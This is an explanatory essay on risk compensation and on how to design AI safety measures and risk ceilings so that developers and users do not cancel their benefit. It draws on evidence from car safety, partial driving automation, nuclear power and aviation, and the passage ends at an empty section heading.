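# Designing AI safety measures and commitments to resist behavioral offsetting

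## How behavior can cancel a safety gain

Behavioral offsetting, or risk compensation, happens when people take more risk because a safeguard has made an activity safer or made it seem safer. For example, winter tires give a driver more grip on icy roads, so she is less likely to crash if she drives as she did before. But if she responds by driving faster, or by making a trip she would otherwise have put off until the thaw, she trades some of that safety for speed or convenience. She need not be reckless or confused about the danger to do this, since the tires reduce the risk that made her drive slowly.

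The same thing can happen with artificial intelligence. Here, a safeguard is any technical or organizational measure meant to lower the chance or size of harm from an AI system. When a safeguard works, the company that built the system may release a more powerful version, and its customers may hand over jobs they had kept for human staff. The economist Philip Trammell gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. This method makes models more reliable, so it may make some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would.

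The offset fraction is the share of a safeguard's expected risk reduction that changed behavior cancels. If engineers expect a safeguard to prevent 100 injuries a year, but it prevents only 70 because people take more risks, the fraction is 0.3. At 1, the whole gain is lost, and above 1, the safeguard has increased the risk. Much of the offset comes through exposure, which covers how much people use a system, who uses it, with what powers and for what tasks. If the chance of harm per task halves but the number of tasks doubles, the expected harm stays the same. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place, and making a product safer can leave it unchanged.

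### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

The best-known evidence comes from cars. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), the US government in the mid to late 1960s required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these devices. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman objected that these estimates left out how drivers would respond. In his account, a driver trades safety against "driving intensity" (speed, thrills and so on) and chooses more intensity when crashes become easier to survive.

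To test this, Peltzman needed to know how many people would have died without the rules. He had a research assistant estimate that death rate statistically and compare it with the actual one. Peltzman recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that the assistant could find no benefit. Useless equipment could have produced the same total, but fewer car occupants died, more pedestrians died, and nonfatal accidents rose. This pattern suggested a change in behavior, because a padded dashboard can't endanger pedestrians unless people drive differently. Peltzman concluded that the offset was "virtually complete", a fraction close to 1. However, the shift from occupants to pedestrians appeared only in his data over time, not in his cross-sectional data.

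Critics went for the statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reported that his time-series equations, once rebuilt, were unstable, and that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, reworked the model to account for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and dropped what he considered distorting proxy measures. Regulation then appeared to have reduced deaths, and he saw no sign of riskier driving in the regulated cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, landed in between: they found some offsetting, but the engineering gains swamped it. Peltzman has since called his own study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still holds that the argument is about the size of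 the response and not its existence. (He also thinks people should wear seat belts.)

### What later studies found

Seat belt laws gave researchers a better test, because US states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They separated deaths of car occupants, whom belts can protect directly, from deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom belts can affect only by changing how people drive. Belt use reduced occupant deaths and had no statistically significant effect on deaths in the other group.

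Cohen and Einav also offered an explanation for some of the earlier findings of offsetting. People buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together without belts causing the deaths. When Cohen and Einav used seat belt laws to isolate changes in belt use that did not come from road conditions, the apparent harm to people outside the car was no longer statistically significant.

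Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, replicated the result and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for a seatbelt violation were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths, again with little sign of harm to people outside the car. However, when they weighted states by population, upgrading a weaker law to a stronger one was associated with more deaths outside the car in three of four specifications, the pattern offsetting would produce.

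A seat belt law should lower deaths by less than a belt lowers its wearer's risk, because the law only moves some people into belts. This explains much of the gap between crash tests and studies of crash records, which find that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent, and studies of whole populations, which find a reduction near 10 percent. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, consider the observed reduction of 5 to 9 percent small and attribute the gap to bias in methods that look only at crashes and ignore behavior. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 30 percent of people wore belts where no law existed, and a strongly enforced law added about 22 percentage points. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45 percent and nobody drives differently, such a law should lower occupant deaths by roughly 11 percent. The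 observed reduction falls short of that by between a fifth and a little over half. Offsetting may not account for the whole shortfall, since cautious people are the most likely to obey a belt law and the drivers most prone to crash may stay unbelted.

In *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, even though safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy them. In *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, Traynor (1993) inferred from individual accident reports that both aggressive and inattentive driving increase as conditions get safer. The finding on inattention matters for AI because a user who stops checking a system's output is also being inattentive rather than seeking risk.

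After NASCAR, the American stock-car series, made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint, serious driver injuries almost vanished but accidents per race increased, according to a 2010 study quoted by the Fraser Institute. The drivers were much better off overall, so whether the rule counts as a failure depends on whose harm is included.

Driver-assistance systems, which take over part of the driving, are at the other end of the range. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) used Texas registrations and accident records to estimate that these systems cut a motorist's risk of any accident by 11 to 14 percent, and of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. Because these estimates come from real roads, they already include the effect of any complacency the systems induce.

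The offset in ordinary driving is probably real and usually partial. Hardly anyone doubts that drivers take more risks when they are better protected. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, describes the economist Armen Alchian's proposal to mount a spear on every steering wheel, pointing at the driver's heart, and his prediction that there would be much less tailgating. The variation in the offset's size needs explaining, since behavior cancels a modest share of the safety gain from one safeguard and nearly all of it, or more than all of it, from another.

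### Trammell's model of a developer

Trammell set out a model in 2024 that gives an answer, using catastrophic risk from AI as its example. People outside a company do an amount of safety work, S. The developer sees S and then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. The system then either causes a catastrophe or proves safe. The probability that everyone survives is

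exp(−C/S)

which equals 1 when C is zero, falls as C rises, and rises with S for any given C above zero.

The developer scores the catastrophe as 0. If all goes well it gets C + k. The constant k is the value of life without the system, measured from the catastrophe upward, so a positive k means that having no AI beats being dead. C is in units of the developer's own satisfaction, which is why it can simply be added. The developer therefore picks C to maximize

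exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

Differentiate with respect to C and set the result to zero:

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0.

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be. That gives C + k = S, or

C = S − k,

with C = 0 whenever S is no bigger than k. Put this back into the survival formula and survival is exp(k/S − 1). For positive k, that number goes down as S goes up. The table works it out for k = 1, first with the developer free to choose and then with C unable to exceed 1.

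| Safety work S | C the developer chooses | Survival | Survival with C capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

When S rises from 2 to 4, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 39 to 22 percent if the developer stayed at C = 1. Instead, the developer moves to C = 3 and the risk rises to 53 percent, which gives an offset fraction of about 1.8. The developer still does better by its own measure, because its expected score rises from 1.2 to 1.9.

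The developer cancels more than the whole safety gain because k is positive and stays fixed as S rises. At the developer's best choice, a little extra C adds the same percentage to the payoff as it takes off the chance of survival. Doubling S halves the percentage taken off, so the developer raises C until C + k has doubled too. With k fixed at 1, C must go from 1 to 3 for C + k to go from 2 to 4, which triples the danger while the protection only doubles. If k were zero, C would exactly double and survival would stay at 37 percent. The LibreTexts chapter describes a driver with preferences of that kind. When the car becomes twice as safe, an engineer expects accident risk to fall from 50 to 25 percent (the textbook uses unrealistically high risks to keep its graph legible), but the driver doubles the intensity and the risk stays at 50 percent. In this version of the model, safety work raises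 survival only if k is negative, which means life without AI is worse than the catastrophe.

Trammell compares safety work to a subsidy for capability. If a government subsidizes carrots, people may eat more carrots but no more potatoes. Similarly, safety work may lead to more capability without improving the odds of survival.

### When the offset is strong and when it is weak

The gloomy result assumes that the developer always wants more C, which is plainly false for most products. Suppose instead that the developer stops wanting more at some level because a bigger system would cost more than it earns. Once S is high enough for the developer to reach that level, C stops growing and all further safety gains improve survival. If the level is 3 and k is 1, survival falls to 47 percent at S = 4 and then starts to rise. It returns to 61 percent, which the developer's caution had provided at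 S = 2, only when S reaches 6. In a less simplified model, the change is gradual and a little offsetting always remains.

The effect of a safety improvement therefore depends on how far fear of harm holds people below the level of risk-taking they would choose if safety were no concern. Airline passengers would gain almost nothing from reckless flying beyond a few minutes and a slightly cheaper ticket, so making planes safer makes flying safer. But if airplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anybody would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. A racing driver can nearly always use a little more speed, which would explain why NASCAR looks so unlike commuting. Trammell's example of extreme restraint is heroin, whose danger keeps most people away. If heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, it might well kill more people than alcohol does.

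Trammell says he does not know whether risk compensation is large or small for AI, and the question can't be settled from his model, which has one developer, no rivals and a single all-or-nothing catastrophe. An early reader objected that risk compensation requires restraint to relax, and that developers were not holding back much for safety's sake and possibly never would, in which case safety work is simply good. Trammell mostly agreed about 2024, but he thought there was a good chance this would change once systems promised enormous benefits at large risk. That seems right, and it means the size of the offset depends on the particular decision. A safeguard causes little offset if the model was going to ship next month anyway, but the offset fraction could be above 1 if the safeguard removes the last reason for keeping a model unreleased.

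A bleaker argument does not depend on any such calculation by the developer. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a fall that would break bones into one that kills her. They reason about AI in the same way. A safety failure will happen eventually, and the more powerful AI is at its first failure, the worse the result. Safety measures delay that failure until AI is more powerful, and one should not do what one expects to make things worse. Cappelen and colleagues reject the reply that safety might outpace danger, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect control requires a precision that destruction does not. They also see serious trouble for the replies that a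 first failure teaches lessons, that AI does good in the meantime, and that people can limit the damage. The reasoning is coherent, but it assumes a lot by treating failure as certain, since preventing failure is the main purpose of a safeguard. The argument also assumes that AI keeps gaining power for as long as the safeguards hold. People decide whether it does, and if they agree to stop while a failure would still be survivable, adding safeguards does not lead to catastrophe.

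### What a design can act on

The most obvious thing to act on is exposure. The last two columns of the table describe the same safety work, and the difference between 47 and 78 percent survival at S = 4 comes entirely from whether C could change. A designer can get some of this benefit without a formal cap on risk by choosing what to make safer. Other things equal, Trammell advises favoring work that protects the medium-capability system people were going to deploy anyway over work that mainly makes a stronger system safe enough to release.

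People respond to the gain they believe in, so its perceived size matters as much as its real size. Suppose safety work doubles S from 2 to 4 for the earlier developer with k = 1. If the developer believes S has quadrupled to 8, it chooses C = 7 and survival drops to 17 percent. If it believes S has only reached 3, it chooses C = 2 and survival stays at 61 percent, the same as before the work. Survival reaches the full 78 percent only if the developer notices no gain. Overstating a safeguard's benefit is therefore dangerous in itself, though whether anyone should keep a safeguard secret is a harder question.

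Offsetting also depends on who bears the losses. In Peltzman's account, seat belts and padded dashboards did not protect pedestrians, who were harmed by the drivers' extra speed. Reason's *Subtle Impact* (1996) reports a similar finding for airbags, whose owners got into and caused more accidents, increasing the risk to others. Trammell's developer dies along with everyone else. More often, a customer or a stranger suffers most of the harm, so the developer has less to fear from a bad outcome, which means a smaller k. Raising k from 1 to 3 at S = 4 lowers the chosen C from 3 to 1 and raises survival from 47 to 78 percent. The developer would still expand as safety improved, but from a more cautious starting point.

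Finally, behavioral responses take time, and a safeguard delivers its full benefit until they begin, so a longer lag is better. Drivers, for example, have to notice that their cars are safer before they change their habits. Early measurements can therefore overstate a safeguard's lasting benefit, although the benefit does not always shrink. In one of the analyses by Anderson and colleagues, the fall in occupant deaths under strongly enforced belt laws grew from about 4 percent in the first year to 8 percent after four years or more. But offsetting those gains would have required millions of drivers to change their habits separately, whereas an AI company can change the exposure of all its users with a single release.

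## Finding who will respond to a safeguard, and measuring the response

A designer starts by listing everyone who could respond to a safeguard, what each could do more of, and how soon. The table below shows what this list might look like for a misuse filter, which is software that reads requests to an AI model and blocks those that look like attempts to build a weapon or break into a computer. The timings are rough guesses, though driving studies give some idea of how fast individual users respond.

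| Party | What it could do more of | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release a stronger model, open it to more people, connect it to more tools, or drop other checks | At the next release |
| Business customer | Give the model more sensitive work, with fewer staff reviewing it | Months, as budgets and contracts come up |
| End user | Hand over longer tasks and check the results less | Days to weeks |
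| Competitor | Bring forward a similar release, citing the first as a precedent | Weeks to months |
| Regulator | Approve wider uses, or put off a stricter rule | Months to years |

The table leaves out people who want to misuse the model. They will reword their requests to get past the filter, which makes it less effective, but feeling safer isn't what motivates them. Engineers should already have allowed for them when estimating how much harm the filter would prevent.

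### Hedlund's four conditions

Most of the parties on such a list will not respond much. A checklist by James Hedlund, a specialist in preventing traffic injuries, helps to find the ones that will. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) sets out its four conditions. The person must notice the measure. It must affect them, either physically or by changing how safe they feel. They must have a reason to change their behavior, and they must be free to do so. If any condition isn't met, Hedlund expects no compensation. For example, most drivers don't know that their car doors contain side-guard beams, so the beams can hardly make them drive faster.

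An ordinary end user of a filtered model fails the first condition because she never asks for anything the filter would block. If she does hear about the filter, she probably still fails the second, since stopping other people from building weapons doesn't make her own answers more accurate. (She may think it does if the company only advertises the model as "safe".) A business customer is more likely to respond. It learns of the filter from the sales material, worries less that someone will misuse its product, and would like to save on staff, although contracts and industry rules may limit its freedom to respond.

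The developer meets all four conditions. It built the filter and has the test results, fewer misuse cases mean fewer lawsuits and scandals, and a wider release brings in money. The developer also decides the terms of release, unless a law or a binding commitment fixes them. The designer of a misuse filter should therefore worry mostly about how the developer will respond. For training that reduces a model's everyday mistakes, end users matter much more, because they see the improvement each time they use the model.

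Hedlund's conditions predict whether someone will respond but give little indication of how strongly. Vrolix also describes six factors proposed by the traffic researcher Rune Elvik, several of which carry over to AI. People adapt more when the safety gain is large, when they were already holding back because of that particular risk, and when the measure prevents accidents instead of making them less severe. One explanation for the last pattern is that drivers can feel better brakes at every stop but don't notice an airbag's effect until a crash. By that reasoning, users should respond more to a model that makes fewer errors than to a backup system that limits the damage from an error. The distinction probably matters less for developers, who read the test results for both.

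### Calculating the offset fraction

To calculate the offset fraction, an evaluator needs the reduction in risk that engineers expected and the reduction that actually happened:

offset fraction = 1 − (actual reduction ÷ expected reduction).

Suppose a model is involved in 1,000 harmful incidents a year, and a safeguard should cut them by 80 percent, to 200. A year later there are 500, a cut of 50 percent. The offset fraction is 1 − 50/80 = 0.375.

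If total harm has fallen by only half, but the safeguard still prevents 80 percent of the harm per task and the mix of tasks is the same, people must be using the model 2.5 times as much. Use would have to grow fivefold to cancel the whole gain. With a safeguard that prevents 99 percent of the harm per task, use would have to grow a hundredfold. This is an argument for very effective safeguards, although software use can grow that much, unlike driving.

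Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, uses an equivalent formula and gives an example from a test track. Drivers in a stationary car judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Restoring their car's full acceleration would have added 0.50 seconds to the safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. Using the margin as a measure of risk, the offset fraction is 0.74.

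### Drivers supervising a partly automated car

Studies of partially automated driving offer the closest parallel to an AI user checking a model's work, because the car steers and controls its speed while the driver has to watch the road and take over when needed. It can take weeks for drivers to become less attentive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reported on ten people who drove a Volvo with such a system for a month (*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, 2020). At first they were about as attentive with automation as without it. By the end they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

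Some groups show no delay. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues followed 29 people driving the same model of car for four weeks (*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, 2025). Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the trial. The third group, recruited because its members drove a lot on highways, was highly distracted from the beginning.

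*Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in larger datasets. In four sets of recordings from everyday driving, drivers did other things more often with the system on than with it available but off. However, a driver may switch the system on because she already wants to write a message, in which case the automation didn't cause all of the distraction. A project described in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) will look for this effect in data on more than 230 drivers, some observed for up to 18 months. Drivers in the foundation's earlier *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023) reported using automation less in riskier road conditions, so choosing when to rely on the system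 may also reduce offsetting.

The effect on crashes is harder to establish. HLDI, a sister organization of IIHS that analyzes insurance claims, saw early evidence that Nissan's system was preventing crashes. Police records later seemed to support this. IIHS (2024) found that cars with the system had 62 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with no crash-avoidance features, while cars with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control but no automated lane centering had 54 percent fewer. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system. Cars with the system were also more likely to have good headlights, and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark.

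IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature with no clear safety benefit of its own. This is consistent with the lower accident rates that Maheshri, Winston and Wu found in Texas if most of the reduction came from emergency braking and similar features. Inattention may have cancelled a real benefit from partial automation, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many crashes the system would prevent if drivers stayed alert. Without that figure, researchers can't calculate an offset fraction, even though the studies show a clear change in behavior.

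### Whether people check what an AI tells them

Recent experiments suggest that users check an AI's answers less when it seems trustworthy, even for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) tested how a chatbot's warmth affected people searching for information, and concluded that warmth nudged them to trust it when they were uncertain. About 87 percent of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some of those who trusted chatbots most checked nothing or asked the same chatbot to confirm its own answer.

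Tools for checking can also increase trust. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for judging AI answers with having only the source document. Both aids could help people verify answers, but an explanation written by a language model made people rely on the AI more, while the other aid, TopK, made them rely on it less and tended to leave them too skeptical. More reliance is a problem only when the answer is wrong, but earlier experiments reviewed in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that explanations can increase reliance whether or not the AI is right. People also relied on AI more when checking it took more effort.

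Hedlund's third condition is motive, and the effort of checking AI output gives users a strong motive to stop. One survey respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said that having to check the results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI." A user who feels this way will probably take a claim of improved accuracy as permission to stop checking.

That remains an inference, since these experiments varied a chatbot's manner and the help available for checking, and none isolated the effect of calling a system safe or accurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an earlier experiment that measured how many errors people detected with and without descriptions of an AI's typical failures. A company could easily test the effect of its own safety claims directly by showing them to some people and not others, then comparing how many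 known errors each group detects in practice tasks.

We have no comparable evidence on developers. The studies above concern individuals, and Trammell's suggestion that better training made companies comfortable with stronger models is a conjecture. Measuring the effect would be hard, because each release differs from the last in many ways and nobody can observe what the developer would have released without the safeguard. The best substitute may be to have the developer record what it would release without the safeguard, and when, before it knows whether the safeguard works. The developer could exaggerate its willingness to release without the safeguard, but a dated record would still be better than asking it to remember its plans later.

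### How the measurement goes wrong

An early measurement can miss the response entirely. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, deaths and injuries fell sharply because drivers were nervous and careful. According to Vrolix, accident rates were back at their old level within a year. An evaluation after one month would have shown a safety benefit that didn't last. With AI, the response can also start before the safeguard is in place, if a developer plans a bigger release around a safeguard that its engineers haven't finished. A baseline taken on launch day would then already include part of the offset.

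Growth in use causes a different error. In the example with 1,000 incidents, suppose use of the model would have doubled even without the safeguard. There would then have been 2,000 incidents without the safeguard, and 400 with it if it had not changed anyone's behavior. The observed 500 is a 75 percent cut, compared with the expected 80 percent, and the offset fraction falls from 0.375 to about 0.06. The same number of incidents can therefore reflect substantial offsetting or almost none, depending on how much of the growth in use the safeguard caused.

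Dividing harm by use can hide the harm a safeguard causes by increasing use. Evans describes a five-year comparison of 400 painted pedestrian crosswalks with 400 unpainted ones, in which cars hit 177 people in the painted crosswalks and 31 in the unpainted ones. Much of the gap arose because more people used the painted crosswalks, but even per pedestrian the rate was about twice as high. If the paint attracted some of those extra pedestrians, the rate per pedestrian leaves out part of the harm it caused. Harm per task would similarly miss the most likely response to an AI safeguard, which is that people use the AI for more tasks. An evaluator also needs to measure total harm, and to track use among products or customers without the safeguard to see how much it would have grown anyway.

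The expected reduction can also be wrong. If engineers tested the safeguard on unusually easy cases and it would have cut harm by only 60 percent without any change in behavior, the observed 50 percent reduction gives an offset fraction of 0.17. The rest of the apparent offset came from overestimating the safeguard's effect in testing.

Counting harms doesn't work for the rarest and worst ones. Suppose a disaster would happen once in 50 years on average without a safeguard. The safeguard should reduce that to once in 250 years, but offsetting makes it once in 100. The chance of five years without a disaster is 90 percent with no safeguard, 95 percent with the safeguard and offsetting, and 98 percent with the safeguard and no offsetting. An evaluator who sees five years without a disaster therefore learns almost nothing about which of these is true.

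For such harms, the evaluator has to measure behavior instead, and users can learn to satisfy the measure. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) studied 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot, which at the time judged attention by whether the driver moved the steering wheel. The rate of warnings that escalated past the first reminder fell by 64 percent between the first week and the fourth. This drop could be mistaken for better attention, but the drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, and they spent more of the period around each alert looking away or doing something else.

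A staged failure is harder to handle out of habit. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, put 45 people through five simulated city drives in a car that tracked their gaze and warned them if they looked away too long. Trust rose with experience, while the share of time people spent looking away stayed near 20 percent, perhaps because of the warnings. On the last drive, the car ignored a speed sign and a construction barrier without alerting the driver. Two of the 22 people who had experienced only a flawless system hit the barrier, as did one of the 23 whose car had regularly told them to take over. The second group reacted faster, which suggests that experiencing a system's limits keeps people alert. However, this group already trusted the car less before the first drive, so experience of the limits may not explain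 the whole difference.

### What to record before introducing a safeguard

Most of these errors are difficult to correct afterwards, because the missing information concerns how people behaved before. A developer should record the following for several months before it announces a safeguard, and continue for at least a year after introducing it:

- the number of users and tasks, and the share of tasks where an error could cause serious harm
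- the tools and permissions that customers give the model, and how long it works without human approval
- how often users check, correct or reject its output, and how many known errors they catch in practice tasks
- incidents and near misses, both in total and per task
- how much risk users, customers and the developer's own staff think the system poses
- the next planned release, including its date, capabilities, intended users and other safety checks
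- the same figures on use and incidents for a similar product or group of customers that won't get the safeguard

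## Setting a ceiling on total risk

Most AI safety commitments have the form "when a model can do Y, safeguard X must be in place". For example, a company may promise to add misuse filters and tighter security before it releases a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie their safeguards to capability, and that their rules largely don't specify who may obtain the capability afterwards. Such rules also don't limit how much people use the model.

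A risk ceiling requires total residual risk to stay below Z, however many safeguards the developer adds. Because it limits total risk, it covers exposure as well as the chance of harm per task. Suppose a model causes one serious failure per million uses, and people use it a million times a year. If a safeguard cuts the failure rate tenfold and customers respond by using the model twenty times as much, expected failures rise from one a year to two.

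| Situation | Serious failures per use | Uses a year | Expected failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
| With the safeguard, same use | 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 0.1 |
| With the safeguard, use grows twentyfold | 1 in 10 million | 20 million | 2 |
| With the safeguard and a ceiling of 0.5 | 1 in 10 million | 5 million | 0.5 |

The developer has done everything the safeguard rule required, but the harm has doubled instead of falling by the 90 percent engineers expected, so the offset fraction is about 2.1. A ceiling of 0.5 failures a year would have required the developer to stop at 5 million uses or make the model even safer. The ceiling also removes the need to work out how much of the growth in use the safeguard caused, since 20 million uses produce two failures a year whether customers came for the safeguard or for a price cut.

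However, a ceiling still allows a developer to offset a safeguard by expanding until risk returns to the ceiling. If the developer had been at the ceiling before the safeguard, with half a million uses a year, the safeguard would let it grow to 5 million uses and cause 0.5 failures a year again. The offset fraction would be 1, although the public would get ten times as much use for the same harm, which may be a good trade. The same can happen in Trammell's model if a rule requires survival to be at least 78 percent. The developer can choose C = 1 when safety work is at 4 and C = 2.5 when it is at 10, and survival stays at 78 percent. That is much better than the 47 and 41 percent that result when the developer chooses freely, but the extra safety work doesn't improve survival. To keep part of the safety gain from each improvement, a regulator has to lower the ceiling as safeguards improve,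 or add a duty to keep reducing risk below it.

### What the rule has to specify

Anyone setting a ceiling on total risk must first decide which harm it limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organizations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A ceiling needs the narrower definition, because otherwise a company could treat profits from wider use as making up for injuries. It should also cover bystanders, who may suffer most of the harm when users become bolder.

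Restricting total harm requires a limit per year or other fixed period. A limit per use, such as one failure in 10 million, protects the individual user but lets total harm grow with the number of uses.

The ceiling can apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. If it applies to each model, a company can double its allowance by selling two models. If each of twelve companies accepts a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes it is about 11 percent a year. An industry-wide ceiling limits this combined risk, but a government would have to divide the allowance among companies and find a share for newcomers. A single company can at least put all its models under one ceiling, and set it by assuming that several other companies will take as much risk as it does.

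Small yearly probabilities also accumulate. A 1 percent chance each year comes to 26 percent over thirty years, and a 0.1 percent chance comes to 3 percent. The rule needs a margin for uncertainty as well. If the failure rate in the example could be three times the engineers' best estimate, the developer should plan for about 1.7 million uses a year instead of 5 million.

Finally, the rule has to specify what happens after a breach, who acts and how fast. For common, minor harms, a breach will show up in the incident count. For catastrophes, nobody can wait for an incident, so a breach has to mean that the estimated risk exceeds the ceiling, and someone has to redo the estimate whenever use grows past a set point. After a breach, the developer might stop taking new customers, remove some of the model's tools or take the model offline. None of this works for an open-weight model, because anyone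 can download and keep its files. Its developer would have to estimate the risk from all future use before releasing it.

### Accidents of different sizes

Very different risks can have the same average harm, so a ceiling on the average doesn't distinguish them. One expected death a year could mean an accident every year that kills one person, or a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a million people. Safety engineers separate these cases with an F/N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both scales are logarithmic because the numbers span many powers of ten. A regulator draws a limit line on the graph, and a plant's whole curve has to stay below it.

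The slope of the line reflects how much extra weight the regulator gives to large accidents. A Dutch guideline for hazardous installations uses

F ≤ 1/(1,000 × N²)

for accidents that kill ten or more. A site may therefore have an accident that kills at least ten people once in 100,000 years, and one that kills at least 100 once in 10 million years. The accident is ten times as deadly but has to be a hundred times as rare.

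For AI, a line like this would detect a form of offsetting that an average can miss. Suppose a safeguard removes most everyday errors, and customers then trust the model to run equipment that it could wreck. Small accidents become rarer and large ones more likely, and the average might even fall. But the Dutch line applies to each site separately. If the number of sites doubles, the national frequency of accidents of every size also doubles, even if every site complies.

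### Numerical targets in nuclear power and aviation

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two safety goals for people living near a reactor. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of their cancer risk from other causes. As working benchmarks, the commission uses one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation and one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000 years.

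American reactors have since run for about 4,000 reactor-years without severe core damage. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they meet the benchmark of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, because the chance of such a record was 67 percent at the benchmark rate and 14 percent at five times that rate. The industry worldwide doesn't seem to have met the benchmark. Power reactors have run for very roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had major meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). This is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one per 7,000 if Fukushima counts as a single accident. However, the American goals didn't apply to most of those plants, and Three Mile Island happened before the commission adopted them.

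The world has had a little over 400 reactors since the late 1980s, so growth in their number has hardly tested the benchmark. At one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, there would be one every 25 years on average with 400 reactors. With 4,000 reactors, there would be one every two and a half years, even though each plant would still meet the benchmark.

The commission also lets plants use up some of their safety margin. Under guidance from 1998, a plant whose calculated core-damage frequency is below the benchmark can apply to make changes that raise it by up to 1 in 100,000 a year. This permits some offsetting, but the regulator sees each trade and limits its size. The arrangement depends on the calculated frequencies being accurate.

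Aviation's best-known risk limit is the US Federal Aviation Administration's, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes as less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. In practice, manufacturers apply this limit separately to each kind of failure that could bring down the aircraft, but regulators derived it from a limit on the total. Past experience showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted system failures in new designs to cause no more than one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that total, which comes to one per billion hours.

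The derivation shows how to divide an allowance for risk among many components, but the figure it starts from is a rate. That rate allows a world fleet flying 60 million hours a year to have six accidents a year from system failures, and twelve if traffic doubles. By the 1990s, traffic growth had become a practical worry. Boeing projected that unless the accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. A US presidential commission cited this projection in 1997 and called for the rate of fatal accidents to fall by 80 percent within ten years. The US rate fell by about that much.

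Since the mid-1970s, the number of airline passengers worldwide has grown about tenfold, while a passenger's chance of dying on a given flight has fallen about fortyfold, so fewer people die in total. Regulators and manufacturers achieved this without a ceiling on total deaths, by improving the rate faster than traffic grew. They had decades to do it, in an industry that loses customers when planes crash. The use of an AI model can grow tenfold in a year or two, so total harm would probably rise under a per-use target unless somebody kept tightening it. It would be simpler for the rule to limit the yearly total.

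### Proposals for AI

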